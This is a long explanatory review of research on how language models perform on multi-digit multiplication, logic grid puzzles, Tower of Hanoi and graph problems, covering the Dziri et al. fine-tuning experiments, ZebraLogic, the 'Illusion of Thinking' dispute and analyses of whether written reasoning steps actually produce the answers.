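Long multiplication is mostly execution, which means carrying out a known procedure whose steps are fixed in advance. A logic grid puzzle also requires search, because the clues come in no useful order and the solver has to find which of them, alone or together, fill the next cell. Searching means looking for steps that lead to a solution and sometimes trying wrong ones.

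The scratchpads of the 2023 study reflect this difference. After the first step in the example with Eric, Peter and Arnold, the algorithm may have to look through ten pairs of clues before it finds two clues that work together. The scratchpad names only the successful pair, so a model given such examples gets no record of the search.

### The 2023 puzzle tests

Quanta Magazine reported that GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes. A puzzle of that size has only four possible solution tables, while one with four houses and four attributes has 331,776. In tests by Dziri and colleagues, accuracy fell towards zero as the puzzles grew.

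Solved examples without steps had helped slightly in multiplication but did not help on these puzzles, and one of the paper's captions describes the results as worse. This is likely because a completed table shows the required format but not the steps used to derive the entries. Examples with full scratchpads raised GPT-4's accuracy at most puzzle sizes, but accuracy still dropped to zero on the hardest puzzles.

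### ZebraLogic and the cost of search

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the 2023 study, is a larger test of the same kind. It has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes. Its generator works like the one in the 2023 study but uses more types of clue than that study's main experiments, such as "not in the same house" and "two houses between".

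The group measured difficulty in two ways. The first was the size of the search space, meaning the number of possible tables before any clues are applied. Extra houses enlarge it faster than extra attributes. Three houses with four attributes allow 1,296 tables, while four houses with three attributes allow 13,824. But a large puzzle can be easy if its clues are direct, so the group also ran each puzzle 32 times through Z3, a widely used program for solving logic problems, and counted conflicts as a rough measure of how much search the puzzle requires. A conflict occurs when Z3 reaches a contradiction and has to undo an earlier assignment. Puzzles with no conflicts can usually be solved by deducing one fact from the next, while puzzles with many conflicts require extensive backtracking.

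Each model saw one solved example and had to fill in the whole grid correctly. The table shows the share of puzzles solved, grouped by the number of possible ways to fill in the grid.

| Model | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
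| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored far higher than the rest on all but the smallest puzzles. The small lead of o1 over R1 is less certain, because Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and kept the best result. Larger Llama models did better than smaller ones on small puzzles, but hardly any better on large ones. These scores date from early 2025, so they are better evidence of what written reasoning adds than of what the models of late 2026 can solve.

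Lin and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary model could catch up with more attempts, by drawing 128 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o. At least one answer was correct for 69.1% of the puzzles, compared with 31.7% for a single answer. On the smallest puzzles, 128 random guesses would often include the solution, so the gain there means little. But on puzzles with 1,000 to a million possible tables, the share solved rose from 19.6% to 92.9%, which guessing cannot explain. On the largest puzzles, it reached only 7%.

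GPT-4o could rarely pick out its own correct answers, however. Taking the most common entries among 32 answers raised the overall score only to 38.0%, and using 128 answers did no better. Asking the model to check its work gave 33.0%, and a second round of checking lowered this to 32.1%. Lin and colleagues treat the 69.1% as a theoretical upper bound because someone who knows the solution has to choose the answer. For this task, a short program could choose it without knowing the solution by testing each answer against the clues, since each puzzle has exactly one table that fits them all.

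Longer reasoning brought a larger gain. An early version of o1 averaged about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, roughly ten times as many tokens as GPT-4o wrote. On puzzles with fewer than 20 Z3 conflicts, its token count grew in step with the amount of search, at about 400 tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, the count levelled off. In summaries of o1's reasoning, Lin and colleagues saw that it often returned to the clues and corrected earlier conclusions, much as Z3 does.

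Multiplication and puzzle failures may therefore have different causes. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 one-digit products and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100, so a model that writes out its work needs only moderately more text. It typically fails when it makes a mistake in a step, loses a carry, or tries to answer without writing the steps. A puzzle solver can reason correctly from each clue and still fail because it follows an unproductive line, keeps a false assumption, or stops before it has tried enough alternatives. The general logic grid problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Lin and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model needs may grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Puzzle solvers can make both kinds of error, since they also have to copy their partial table correctly at every step.

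### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A study from Apple in June 2025 brought puzzle failures to wide public attention. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size:

- **Tower of Hanoi** has three pegs and a stack of n disks. The solver moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
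- **River Crossing** has n actors and their n agents, who share a boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The boat holds two people for two or three pairs, and three people for more pairs.
- **Checker Jumping** has n red and n blue pieces in a row with one gap between the colours. The two colours must change places by sliding forward into the gap or jumping over one piece of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
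- **Blocks World** asks for a rearrangement of stacked blocks.

The researchers tested o3-mini and two pairs of related models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They collected 25 answers for each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, all the models scored close to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 or 255 moves. In River Crossing, it had mostly collapsed by three pairs, which take only 11 moves.

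As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they unexpectedly began to write shorter ones, although most were far below their limit of about 64,000 tokens. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted it as a limit on how much models can use extra reasoning. They also tested Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping with a solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to execute it instead of searching for a solution. The models failed at about the same sizes as before.

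The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), attributes the collapse to the design of the tests. Its main objections are that answers could be too long for the models' output limits, that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and that a list of moves is a poor test of whether a model understands the method. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing and acknowledges errors in an earlier version.

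At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the output limit, but a list for 13 disks takes about 82,000 and exceeds it. Shojaee and colleagues removed sizes above 12 from their revised version. A list for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at that size. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

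That explains shortened lists but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. They also ran R1 without random token sampling to test whether unlucky token choices in long answers caused the failures. R1 collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with random sampling.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the answers are too long. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, giving it the resulting position with each new request. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. The study used only one model and ten trials per size, so it cannot locate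 the limit precisely, but its results make answer length unlikely to be the main cause.

Lawsen's second objection, that some of the puzzles were unsolvable, was correct. Under the rules, a boat that holds three people cannot take six or more pairs across the river, yet the original study counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. The revised version uses fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their main finding stands because the models already failed at three pairs.

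When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier to plan because a boat for four allows a simple routine in which one pair takes another across, comes back and fetches the next. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the routine never breaks a rule, and moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings. With five pairs and a boat for three, this routine is impossible and very few sequences work, so the solver has to search for one. Gemini was more reliable at carrying out a long, repetitive plan than at finding a short, difficult one.

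Lawsen asked several models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although the full solution has 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. A larger problem is that the program is a standard textbook exercise, which a model may remember. Shojaee and colleagues make this point in defence of their ban on tools, and add that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. The programs show that the models had access to the method, but models of the same kind often failed to carry it out when they had to list the moves.

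Lawsen also objects to measuring difficulty by the number of moves. Each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a fixed rule, so a long solution needs no search. Blocks World has far more options at each turn, and Apple's prompt asked for a solution with the fewest possible moves. Finding one is NP-hard, but the checking program accepted any valid solution, so models that followed the prompt may have attempted a harder task than the one the study scored.

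### Execution with the strategy supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) later tested execution separately, using a simple repeated task for which the models had both the knowledge and the plan. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but their accuracy fell as the steps accumulated. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer. The models had to answer without intermediate reasoning, so the result does not apply directly to reasoning models.

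Splitting up the work can prevent most of this decline. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than a million moves. Their system asks a model for one move at a time and supplies only the information needed for that move. It discards answers with suspicious formatting and repeats the question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

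`1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)`

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about one error per million moves, so a run of that length would probably still contain an error. A lead of four votes reduces the chance of any error in the whole run to about 1%. Relatively small models without special reasoning training were sufficient. The model wrote out the new position along with each move, but ordinary software passed that position to the next request and counted the votes, so the success should be credited to the whole system.

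Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this holds in Tower of Hanoi but not in Checker Jumping. They described the best strategy in the prompt and asked for each move separately. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but with 12 or more pieces per colour, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few steps. GPT-5.2 had such steps at 15 pieces per colour. On these steps, more votes only make the wrong move more likely to be chosen, and a single wrong move ruins the solution.

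Different models had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty does not lie in the puzzle alone. Pushkin and Abbé reduced this difficulty by having the model write eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and by combining predictions made from neighbouring positions. Moves that look wrong from one position can become clearer once the moves that follow are written out. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces per colour, which take 195 moves. Execution errors are thus not always small random slips, even when the prompt states the rule. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so their error rates may be lower with more reasoning.

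### Large graphs in text and in code

*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison between written reasoning and programs to graph problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network. It has 202 tasks on graphs with 10 to 10,000 nodes. Models either worked out the answer in text or wrote a program. When they wrote a program, the graph was either in the prompt or in a separate file. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over six model families.

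| Nodes | Text | Program, graph in prompt | Program, graph in file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7% | 77.9% | 77.7% |
| 100 | 38.8% | 52.3% | 74.3% |
| 1,000 | 19.8% | 23.1% | 71.4% |
| 10,000 | 10.4% | 14.2% | 46.3% |

Programs held up well only when they could read the graph from a file. When the graph was in the prompt, their accuracy fell almost as steeply as that of text answers. A 10,000-node graph takes up about 117,000 tokens, and across all graph sizes the models correctly extracted the graph from the prompt only 54.5% of the time on average. Much of the decline in the text column may therefore come from reading and copying a very long input rather than from failing to find the right method. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining decline with files mainly to programs that ran out of time or memory. The models tested included o4-mini and several open models, but not the strongest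 systems of late 2026.

Besides size, difficulty also depended on how many basic problems a task combined and where the task came from. When a task combined four basic problems instead of one, text accuracy fell from 39.6% to 25.1%, and accuracy with files fell from 74.1% to 52.9%. On graphs with just ten nodes, strong models scored 97.8% on classical problems, which existing program libraries can often solve with a single command. They scored between 72.5% and 85.0% on problems from the programming practice website LeetCode, because they more often had to devise the method themselves.

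## Training GPT-3 on the tasks themselves

A model may fail at long multiplication simply because it has seen too few examples. To test this, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on all three tasks with as many examples as they could afford. If the model still failed on larger problems, a shortage of examples would be a much weaker explanation. Dziri explains the group's aim in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025), saying that models that truly understand a task "should get the implicit algorithm".

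### Questions and answers without steps

In the first experiment, each example consisted of a question and its answer, such as "What is 4 times 32?" and "128", with no intermediate steps. For multiplication and the dynamic programming task, the group generated every possible problem up to a size limit and held back 10% for validation and 10% for testing. There were far too many possible puzzles to generate them all, so the group trained the model on only a sample.

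| Task | Examples | Sizes in training | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | about 1.8 million | up to 3 × 3 and 4 × 2 digits | 14 |
| Dynamic programming | about 142,000 | lists of up to 5 numbers | 4 |
| Logic grid puzzles | about 41,000 | 2 × 2 to 4 × 4 | 12 |

The paper's appendix reverses the main text's figures for puzzles and lists, but counting the possible lists supports the main text. There are 11 + 11² + 11³ + 11⁴ + 11⁵ = 177,155 lists of up to five numbers, and 80% of that is about 142,000.

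After fine-tuning, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger problems in all three tasks. The paper presents these results mainly as charts, but Quanta Magazine reports that the fine-tuned model got only 2% of products of a four-digit and a three-digit number right. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had scored 4% on products of this size and 9% on products of two three-digit numbers, according to Dziri and colleagues. Fine-tuning therefore raised accuracy on the smaller products from 9% to nearly perfect but did not improve it on the larger ones. The drop from 4% to 2% is too small to show that fine-tuning made the model worse.

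The success within the training range is also less impressive than it looks. The 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers include both 457 × 386 and 386 × 457. If the group split the problems at random, about 80% of the test questions also appeared in the training data with the two numbers swapped, and a model could answer those by recalling the product. Recall alone would not produce near-perfect accuracy, so GPT-3 must have learned something that works for unfamiliar numbers, though it did not work for numbers of unfamiliar lengths.

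The group also divided the problems by the depth or width of their computation graphs, trained on the smaller graphs and tested on the larger ones, and found the same pattern. This result adds little independent evidence, because depth and width largely follow from problem size. In the dynamic programming task, for example, testing on deeper graphs means testing on longer lists.

### A check on tokenization

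GPT-3 receives numbers in chunks of varying length, which could make it hard to line up digits. To test this, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT2-XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, from scratch on about 90 million products of numbers with up to four digits. Each digit and mathematical symbol had its own token. The model still performed poorly and failed on test products of two three-digit numbers.

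Single-digit tokens are therefore not enough on their own. But the check can't show how much tokenization contributed to GPT-3's failures, because the group also changed the model, its size and its prior training. GPT-3 had learned the task it was trained on but could not extend it, whereas GPT2-XL had not learned its task, since it failed on three-digit products that were within its training range. One possible reason is that fewer than 1% of its 90 million training examples were products of two three-digit numbers, while about 81 million were products of two four-digit numbers. The paper does not give the length of the training run, so undertraining is another possibility.

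### Training on written steps

Scratchpads should make it easier for a model to generalize to longer multiplications, because each line involves little more than a one-digit product and a carry, and a longer multiplication mostly needs more lines of the same kind. In the second experiment, the group therefore fine-tuned GPT-3 on questions with complete scratchpads.

The model learned faster from scratchpads than from bare answers and again became nearly perfect within the training range, but it still failed on larger problems in all three tasks. Dziri and colleagues concluded that even direct guidance on the steps had not taught the model to apply them generally. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment provided, because a model that had learned the written procedure should have been able to continue it for a few more lines.

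The multiplication range was smaller this time. The main text describes the same splits as before, but according to the appendix, scratchpad training went only up to three digits by two. Another version limited the answer to five digits. Products of two three-digit numbers, which the first experiment trained on, were therefore outside the range. The failure was also not quite total, because the group's later error analysis includes correct answers to four-by-two-digit products, though most of them have a mistake somewhere in the steps.

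The format may account for part of the failure. A four-digit multiplier needs a fourth partial product, which no training example contained. The one-line addition at the end also gets harder as the numbers grow. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a similar weakness in very small models. For 983 × 43, one of them calculated all six partial products correctly but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The final addition was the main point of failure, and accuracy on multi-digit multiplication was 0% overall. These models were far smaller than GPT-3 and used a different scratchpad, so the comparison only shows that a model can get the other steps right and still fail at a one-line sum.

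The puzzle scratchpads left out the search, and the dynamic programming scratchpads contained false inequalities. These flaws may also have hurt the model's performance, but the group did not train a model on corrected scratchpads, so it is unclear how much either one mattered.

A prompting result also makes it harder to generalize from GPT-3 to other transformers. According to Dziri's account for the Allen Institute, GPT-4's accuracy on products of two three-digit numbers rose from 59% to 92% when the prompt included a few scratchpads. GPT-4 could therefore use scratchpads quite well on products of a size that was already outside GPT-3's range after thousands of training examples, although GPT-4 still failed on the hardest products.

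### The search for grokking

Some networks first fit their training data and begin to generalize only much later, an effect called grokking. The third experiment tested whether GPT-3 would do this if training continued. It covered only multiplication because of cost.

| Training data | Steps | Passes through the data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 420,000 | 60 | $50,000 |
| Questions and scratchpads | 30,000 | 40 | $40,000 |

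Each training step adjusts the model's parameters once, based on a batch of examples. Both runs continued well after accuracy stopped improving on problems within the training range, but accuracy on larger problems did not rise. Dziri and colleagues speculate that multiplication may be too difficult for the model to form the well-structured internal representation that other researchers have linked to grokking, but the experiment did not test this.

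*Grokking* (2022), which first reported this delayed generalization, trained small transformers on equations with two inputs and one result. In one case, accuracy on held-out equations began to rise above chance only after 1,000 times as many steps as the model had needed to fit the training equations. *Grokfast* (2024) repeated an experiment of this kind with multiplication modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after division by 97) and found that generalizing took about 97 times as many steps as fitting the training equations.

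The GPT-3 runs were short by comparison. The run on questions and answers lasted about four times as long as the ordinary fine-tuning, and the scratchpad run two and a half times as long. Even if accuracy had levelled off after one pass through the training data, the longer run would have lasted only 60 times as long as it took to reach that point. The older figures are only a rough guide, however, because the delay was much shorter when the small transformers had more training data, and GPT-3 had a great deal.

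The experiments also measured different things. The small transformers had to complete equations of the same kind and size as those in training, and GPT-3 could already do the equivalent almost perfectly. Dziri and colleagues were waiting for GPT-3 to succeed on larger problems. This was a reasonable idea, since they took their approach from Shikhar Murty and colleagues, who had reported grokking of hierarchical structure. But grokking on held-out equations gives little reason to expect a model to suddenly handle longer numbers.

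The null result therefore rules out a fairly quick transition under this training method, but not a later one. Dziri and colleagues argue that reaching it through longer training would be inefficient and impossible to scale. That is a sound practical objection, but it concerns how much training a transformer would need to learn the procedure, not whether it can learn it.

### The cost of covering every product

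The group also estimated the cost of fine-tuning GPT-3 on every product of numbers with up to five digits, which would take about 9.1 billion examples. At $0.02 per thousand tokens, four passes through the data would cost an estimated $12 million for questions and answers and $700 million for scratchpads.

The two figures use different assumptions from the accompanying text. At the stated 20 tokens per question and answer, the full set would cost about $14.5 million, of which the five-by-five-digit products account for almost $13 million. At the stated 250 tokens per scratchpad, the five-by-five-digit products would cost about $160 million. The $700 million figure implies around 1,080 tokens per scratchpad for the same problems, which is more realistic for a calculation with 25 one-digit products, each with its own numbered step.

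These prices explain why the experiments stopped at small numbers. They are weaker evidence of what it takes to learn multiplication, because someone who learns a general procedure does not need to see every case. Exhaustive training would not show whether a model had learned such a procedure either. A model trained on most five-digit products might answer the rest correctly and still fail at six digits, just as GPT-3 succeeded at three-by-three-digit multiplication and failed at four by three.

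### Limits of the design

The group may not have trained the version of GPT-3 that the paper names, text-davinci-003, which was trained to follow instructions. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in the developer forum thread *Fine-Tuning the models*, only older base models such as davinci could be fine-tuned. But in another thread, *Unable to fine tune on any model besides base models*, a user reports having fine-tuned text-davinci-003 before access ended, so the paper may be right. If the group trained davinci instead, the scores of 9% and 4% before fine-tuning come from a different model, and the before-and-after comparison is less exact.

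OpenAI's interface let the group choose the number of passes, the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. It did not let them change the network or look inside it. They could see that the model failed on longer numbers, but not whether it had learned part of a general method, lost track of digit positions or relied on something else.

They also kept the usual order of digits, so the leading digit comes before the carries that can affect it. Other researchers often reverse the digits to make the task easier. For example, *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reverses the digits of the two factors, citing earlier evidence that this helps some transformers generalize.

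The training objective may also matter. Fine-tuning trained GPT-3 to predict the next token of the answer or scratchpad, and a model can get better at this without learning a method that works at every length. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) found that a model with standard fine-tuning learned a solution that lacked the necessary links between distant digits, while adding a training signal led the model to learn the task.

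The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which Cem Anil and colleagues also found failure on longer problems, across several tasks and architectures. The 2023 result is therefore unlikely to be due to one interface or one set of examples. It is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on small problems, even a great many of them, does not reliably teach a transformer to solve larger ones.

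Dziri and colleagues went further and wrote that the model "cannot learn the underlying computational rules". Elsewhere in the paper, they concede that their budget and limited access to models such as GPT-4 kept them from using more data or training for longer, and they invite groups with more resources to try. Their experiments leave open whether a stronger model, a scratchpad that also shows the final addition, a different digit order or another training method would have produced a procedure that works beyond the training range.

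## Do correct answers come from matching patterns in the training data?

The fine-tuning results do not show how GPT-3 found its correct answers within the training range. Dziri and colleagues could not look inside the models, so they searched the outputs for signs of pattern matching. They examined which digits were correct in the models' wrong answers, how often parts of a computation had appeared in the training data, and what kinds of mistakes the written steps contained.

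### Digits that are easy to guess

The first and last digits of a product are much easier to find than the ones in the middle. For example, 4,217 × 3,586 must end in 2, because 7 × 6 = 42, and it probably starts with 1, because 4,000 × 3,600 is 14.4 million. A model could therefore get the first and last digits right without multiplying the numbers in full.

To predict which digits a model might guess in this way, Dziri and colleagues used relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about one output element that certain input elements remove:

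`RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)`

Here Y is an output element, such as the last digit of the product, and X is a set of input elements. H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The result is 0 if X gives no information about Y and 1 if X determines Y.

The last digit of a product of two random numbers has an entropy of about 3.03 bits. If one factor ends in 5, the product must end in 0 or 5, but if it ends in 3, the product can end in any digit. Averaged over all ten possible last digits of one factor, 2.36 bits of uncertainty remain, so the relative information gain is (3.03 − 2.36) / 3.03, or about 0.22. The last digits of both factors together determine the product's last digit, so their relative information gain is 1.

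The table gives the main values for two five-digit numbers. They are almost the same for three and four digits.

| Known input digits | Digit of the product | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of one factor | last | 0.223 |
| Last digits of both factors | last | 1.000 |
| Last digits of both factors | second to last | 0.101 |
| First digit of one factor | first | 0.199 |
| First digits of both factors | first | 0.793 |
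| First digits of both factors | second | 0.088 |

No other pair of input digits is more informative about the second digit or the second to last, and no pair reaches even 0.01 for digits further inside. Inner digits can still be predicted despite these low values, but a shortcut has to use more of the input. For example, the last two digits of each factor, four digits in all, determine the last two digits of the product.

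The first-digit value of 0.793 only roughly indicates how easy the first written digit is to guess. The calculation treats every product of two five-digit numbers as having ten digits, so about one product in six starts with a zero that a model would not write.

The models' partly correct answers fitted the predictions. Even where GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3 almost never got the whole product right, they often got its first and last digits, size and number of trailing zeros right. This happened with and without scratchpads.

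In the dynamic programming task, the first number in a list removes 69% of the uncertainty about whether it belongs to the best selection, and the first three numbers remove about 97%. A model can therefore decide the first position quite well without looking at the rest of the list. All the models the group analysed were most accurate at that position. GPT-4 also did well at the last position, the only other one that is easy by this measure. GPT-3 often wrote lists of the wrong length, so the group could not check its last position.

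Chunyuan Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found the same pattern in newer models. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply three- to five-digit numbers without writing out the steps. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but their accuracy on the middle digits dropped to about 10%, the rate expected from random guessing. Middle digits depend on more of the input. In 48 × 39 = 1,872, for example, the final 2 depends only on 8 × 9 = 72, but the 7 before it depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the carry from 72. The researchers conclude that models first learn shortcuts that use few input digits and add more complicated ones only as training continues.

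Accuracy on the first and last digits is weak evidence for pattern matching, because a correct but unreliable procedure would produce it too. The last digit requires only a single one-digit product and no carry, and an error in a middle column usually leaves the first digit unchanged. Relative information gain describes the task, so it doesn't show which method the model uses. Chance-level accuracy on the middle digits is stronger evidence, since a model that worked through the columns would have to make errors constantly to do so badly.

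Some models also miss digits that the measure marks as easy. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) tested two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B on multiplication, giving each model two solved examples before a new problem. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, both Llama models wrote the correct first digit with high confidence, but they gave the final 4 only about 20% of the time and were more likely to end the answer before the sixth digit.

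When Gambardella and colleagues supplied all the correct digits except the last, the models did much better at predicting the last digit. On five-digit products, the average probability that Llama 2-13B gave to the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43. The earlier digits are not needed to calculate the last one, so the improvement must have another cause. The researchers suspect that a model which has already written wrong digits may go on to write more of them. The averages cover only ten problems per size, but they show that models do not always use an easy shortcut. Relative information gain may predict what a model learns when it trains on the task better than it predicts what a general model does with a few examples.

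### Pieces of computations in the training data

The second analysis tested the pattern-matching hypothesis more directly by comparing how often the pieces behind right and wrong answers appeared in the training data.

To count the pieces, Dziri and colleagues defined a node's full computation as the part of the computation graph containing the node and its ancestors, which are all the values that led to it. A full computation counts as seen if the same graph leads to some node in a training problem. In 7 × 49, the tens column gives 8 + 6 = 14. The full computation of this 14 contains the input digits 7, 4 and 9, the products 63 and 28, the carry 6, the digit 8 and the 14 itself. The same values lead to a 14 in 7 × 149, so this full computation counts as seen if the model was trained on 7 × 149. The full computation of the hundreds digit in 7 × 49 does not, because the hundreds column of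 7 × 149 has an extra 7 to add.

For multiplication and dynamic programming, full computations from correctly answered test problems appeared significantly more often in the training data than those from wrongly answered ones. For deep pieces of these computations, both frequencies approached zero because no test problem was also a training problem. Dziri and colleagues concluded that pattern matching, rather than a general ability to reason, may explain the correct answers.

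The result is a correlation, and problem size could explain part of it. Short numbers are easier to multiply, and their computations consist of smaller pieces, which recur in more training problems. The group compared pieces of equal depth, which reduces the effect of size but doesn't remove it, because two pieces of the same depth can involve different numbers of input digits.

The group's counting method may also have favoured its hypothesis. The formal definition takes the pieces from the graph the model wrote, not the correct graph, while the training graphs contain only correct computations. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 53, neither this step nor anything that follows from it can match the training data. Wrong answers would then score lower even if frequency had no effect on the model. The paper's informal description instead refers to the computations "needed to solve an instance", which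 would avoid this bias, so it is unclear which version the group used.

For both tasks, the training data also included most of the possible problems up to a certain size, so pieces with the same number of input digits should be about equally common. A large difference in frequency would have to come mainly from problem size or from the models' own errors. The finding fits the pattern-matching hypothesis but does little to distinguish it from the alternatives.

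### Mistakes in the written steps

For the third analysis, Dziri and colleagues compared each step of a model's scratchpad with the correct computation graph. They call a node fully correct if it and all its ancestors have the right values and result from correct operations. They divide the remaining nodes into three types of error:

- A **local error** is a wrong step from correct inputs.
- A **propagation error** is a correct step from wrong inputs.
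- A **restoration error** is a correct value reached by a wrong step.

An example with all three starts from the earlier slip, 7 × 9 = 53, and adds a second one in the tens column of 7 × 49:

| Step | Written value | Correct value | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 | 53 | 63 | local error |
| Units digit of this product | 3 | 3 | propagation error |
| Carry from this product | 5 | 6 | propagation error |
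| 7 × 4 | 28 | 28 | fully correct |
| Tens column, written as 8 + 5 | 14 | 14 | restoration error |
| Final answer | 343 | 343 | no type fits |

In the tens column, the calculation adds 8 + 5 and gets 14 instead of 13. A faultless calculation would have added 8 + 6 there, so 14 is the right value. Every later step is also right, including the answer. The answer is still not fully correct, because the wrong 53 is among its ancestors, but it does not fit any of the three error definitions either.

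Dziri and colleagues applied this scheme to GPT-4 prompted with scratchpads and to GPT-3 fine-tuned on them. Nearly all nodes in the first layers were fully correct, but the share fell sharply towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors were usually more common than local errors. The researchers took both findings as signs that the models can carry out single steps, perhaps because they memorized them, but cannot plan and combine several.

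However, we should expect an excess of propagation errors from almost any solver. In the graph for 7 × 49, seven nodes descend from the product of 7 and 9, so one local error there can cause up to seven propagation errors. A pupil who knows long multiplication but makes one early slip would show the same excess. The finding therefore supports the error-propagation hypothesis more than the pattern-matching hypothesis.

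Restoration errors are better evidence of memorization, since the correct value must have come from somewhere other than the written step. They were common in the puzzles and the dynamic programming task. But many nodes in the dynamic programming graph are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to select a number, so a faulty step can often produce the right value by luck.

Restoration errors were rare in multiplication, but Dziri and colleagues found another sign of memorization. When GPT-3 gave the correct product of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size outside its scratchpad training, its steps contained at least one error in 82.3% of cases. The researchers suggest that the pre-training data contained many multiplication questions with answers, but few intermediate steps.

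Memorization of exact products probably doesn't explain every case, because there are 810,000 problems of this size and most must be rare in ordinary text. GPT-3 may instead have worked out some answers directly from the question, at least approximately, and used the scratchpad only in part. Some of the errors may also be harmless, because the researchers counted any value without a counterpart in the correct graph as wrong, even if the model had only taken a different route. The percentage covers only correct answers, and the paper does not report how many there were. The result is good evidence that GPT-3 often did not reach its answer through the steps it wrote, but it does not show how GPT-3 did reach it.

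### Whether answers depend on the written steps

Later studies found the same mismatch between answers and steps in other settings. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked the steps that a model wrote for grade-school mathematics problems. Across three groups of problems with increasing numbers of operations, the share of correct answers with invalid steps rose from 0.5% to 7.5% and then to 31.6%. The model was trained on correct steps, so faulty training examples do not explain the errors.

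Other experiments deliberately corrupted the training steps. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes transformers that learned to solve mazes from examples in which some or all of the written steps belonged to a different maze. The models found correct solutions about as reliably when every example had the wrong steps as when every example had the right ones. Accuracy dipped only when the training data included both. Steps unrelated to a problem can't be the procedure that solves it, so these models must have found their solutions another way.

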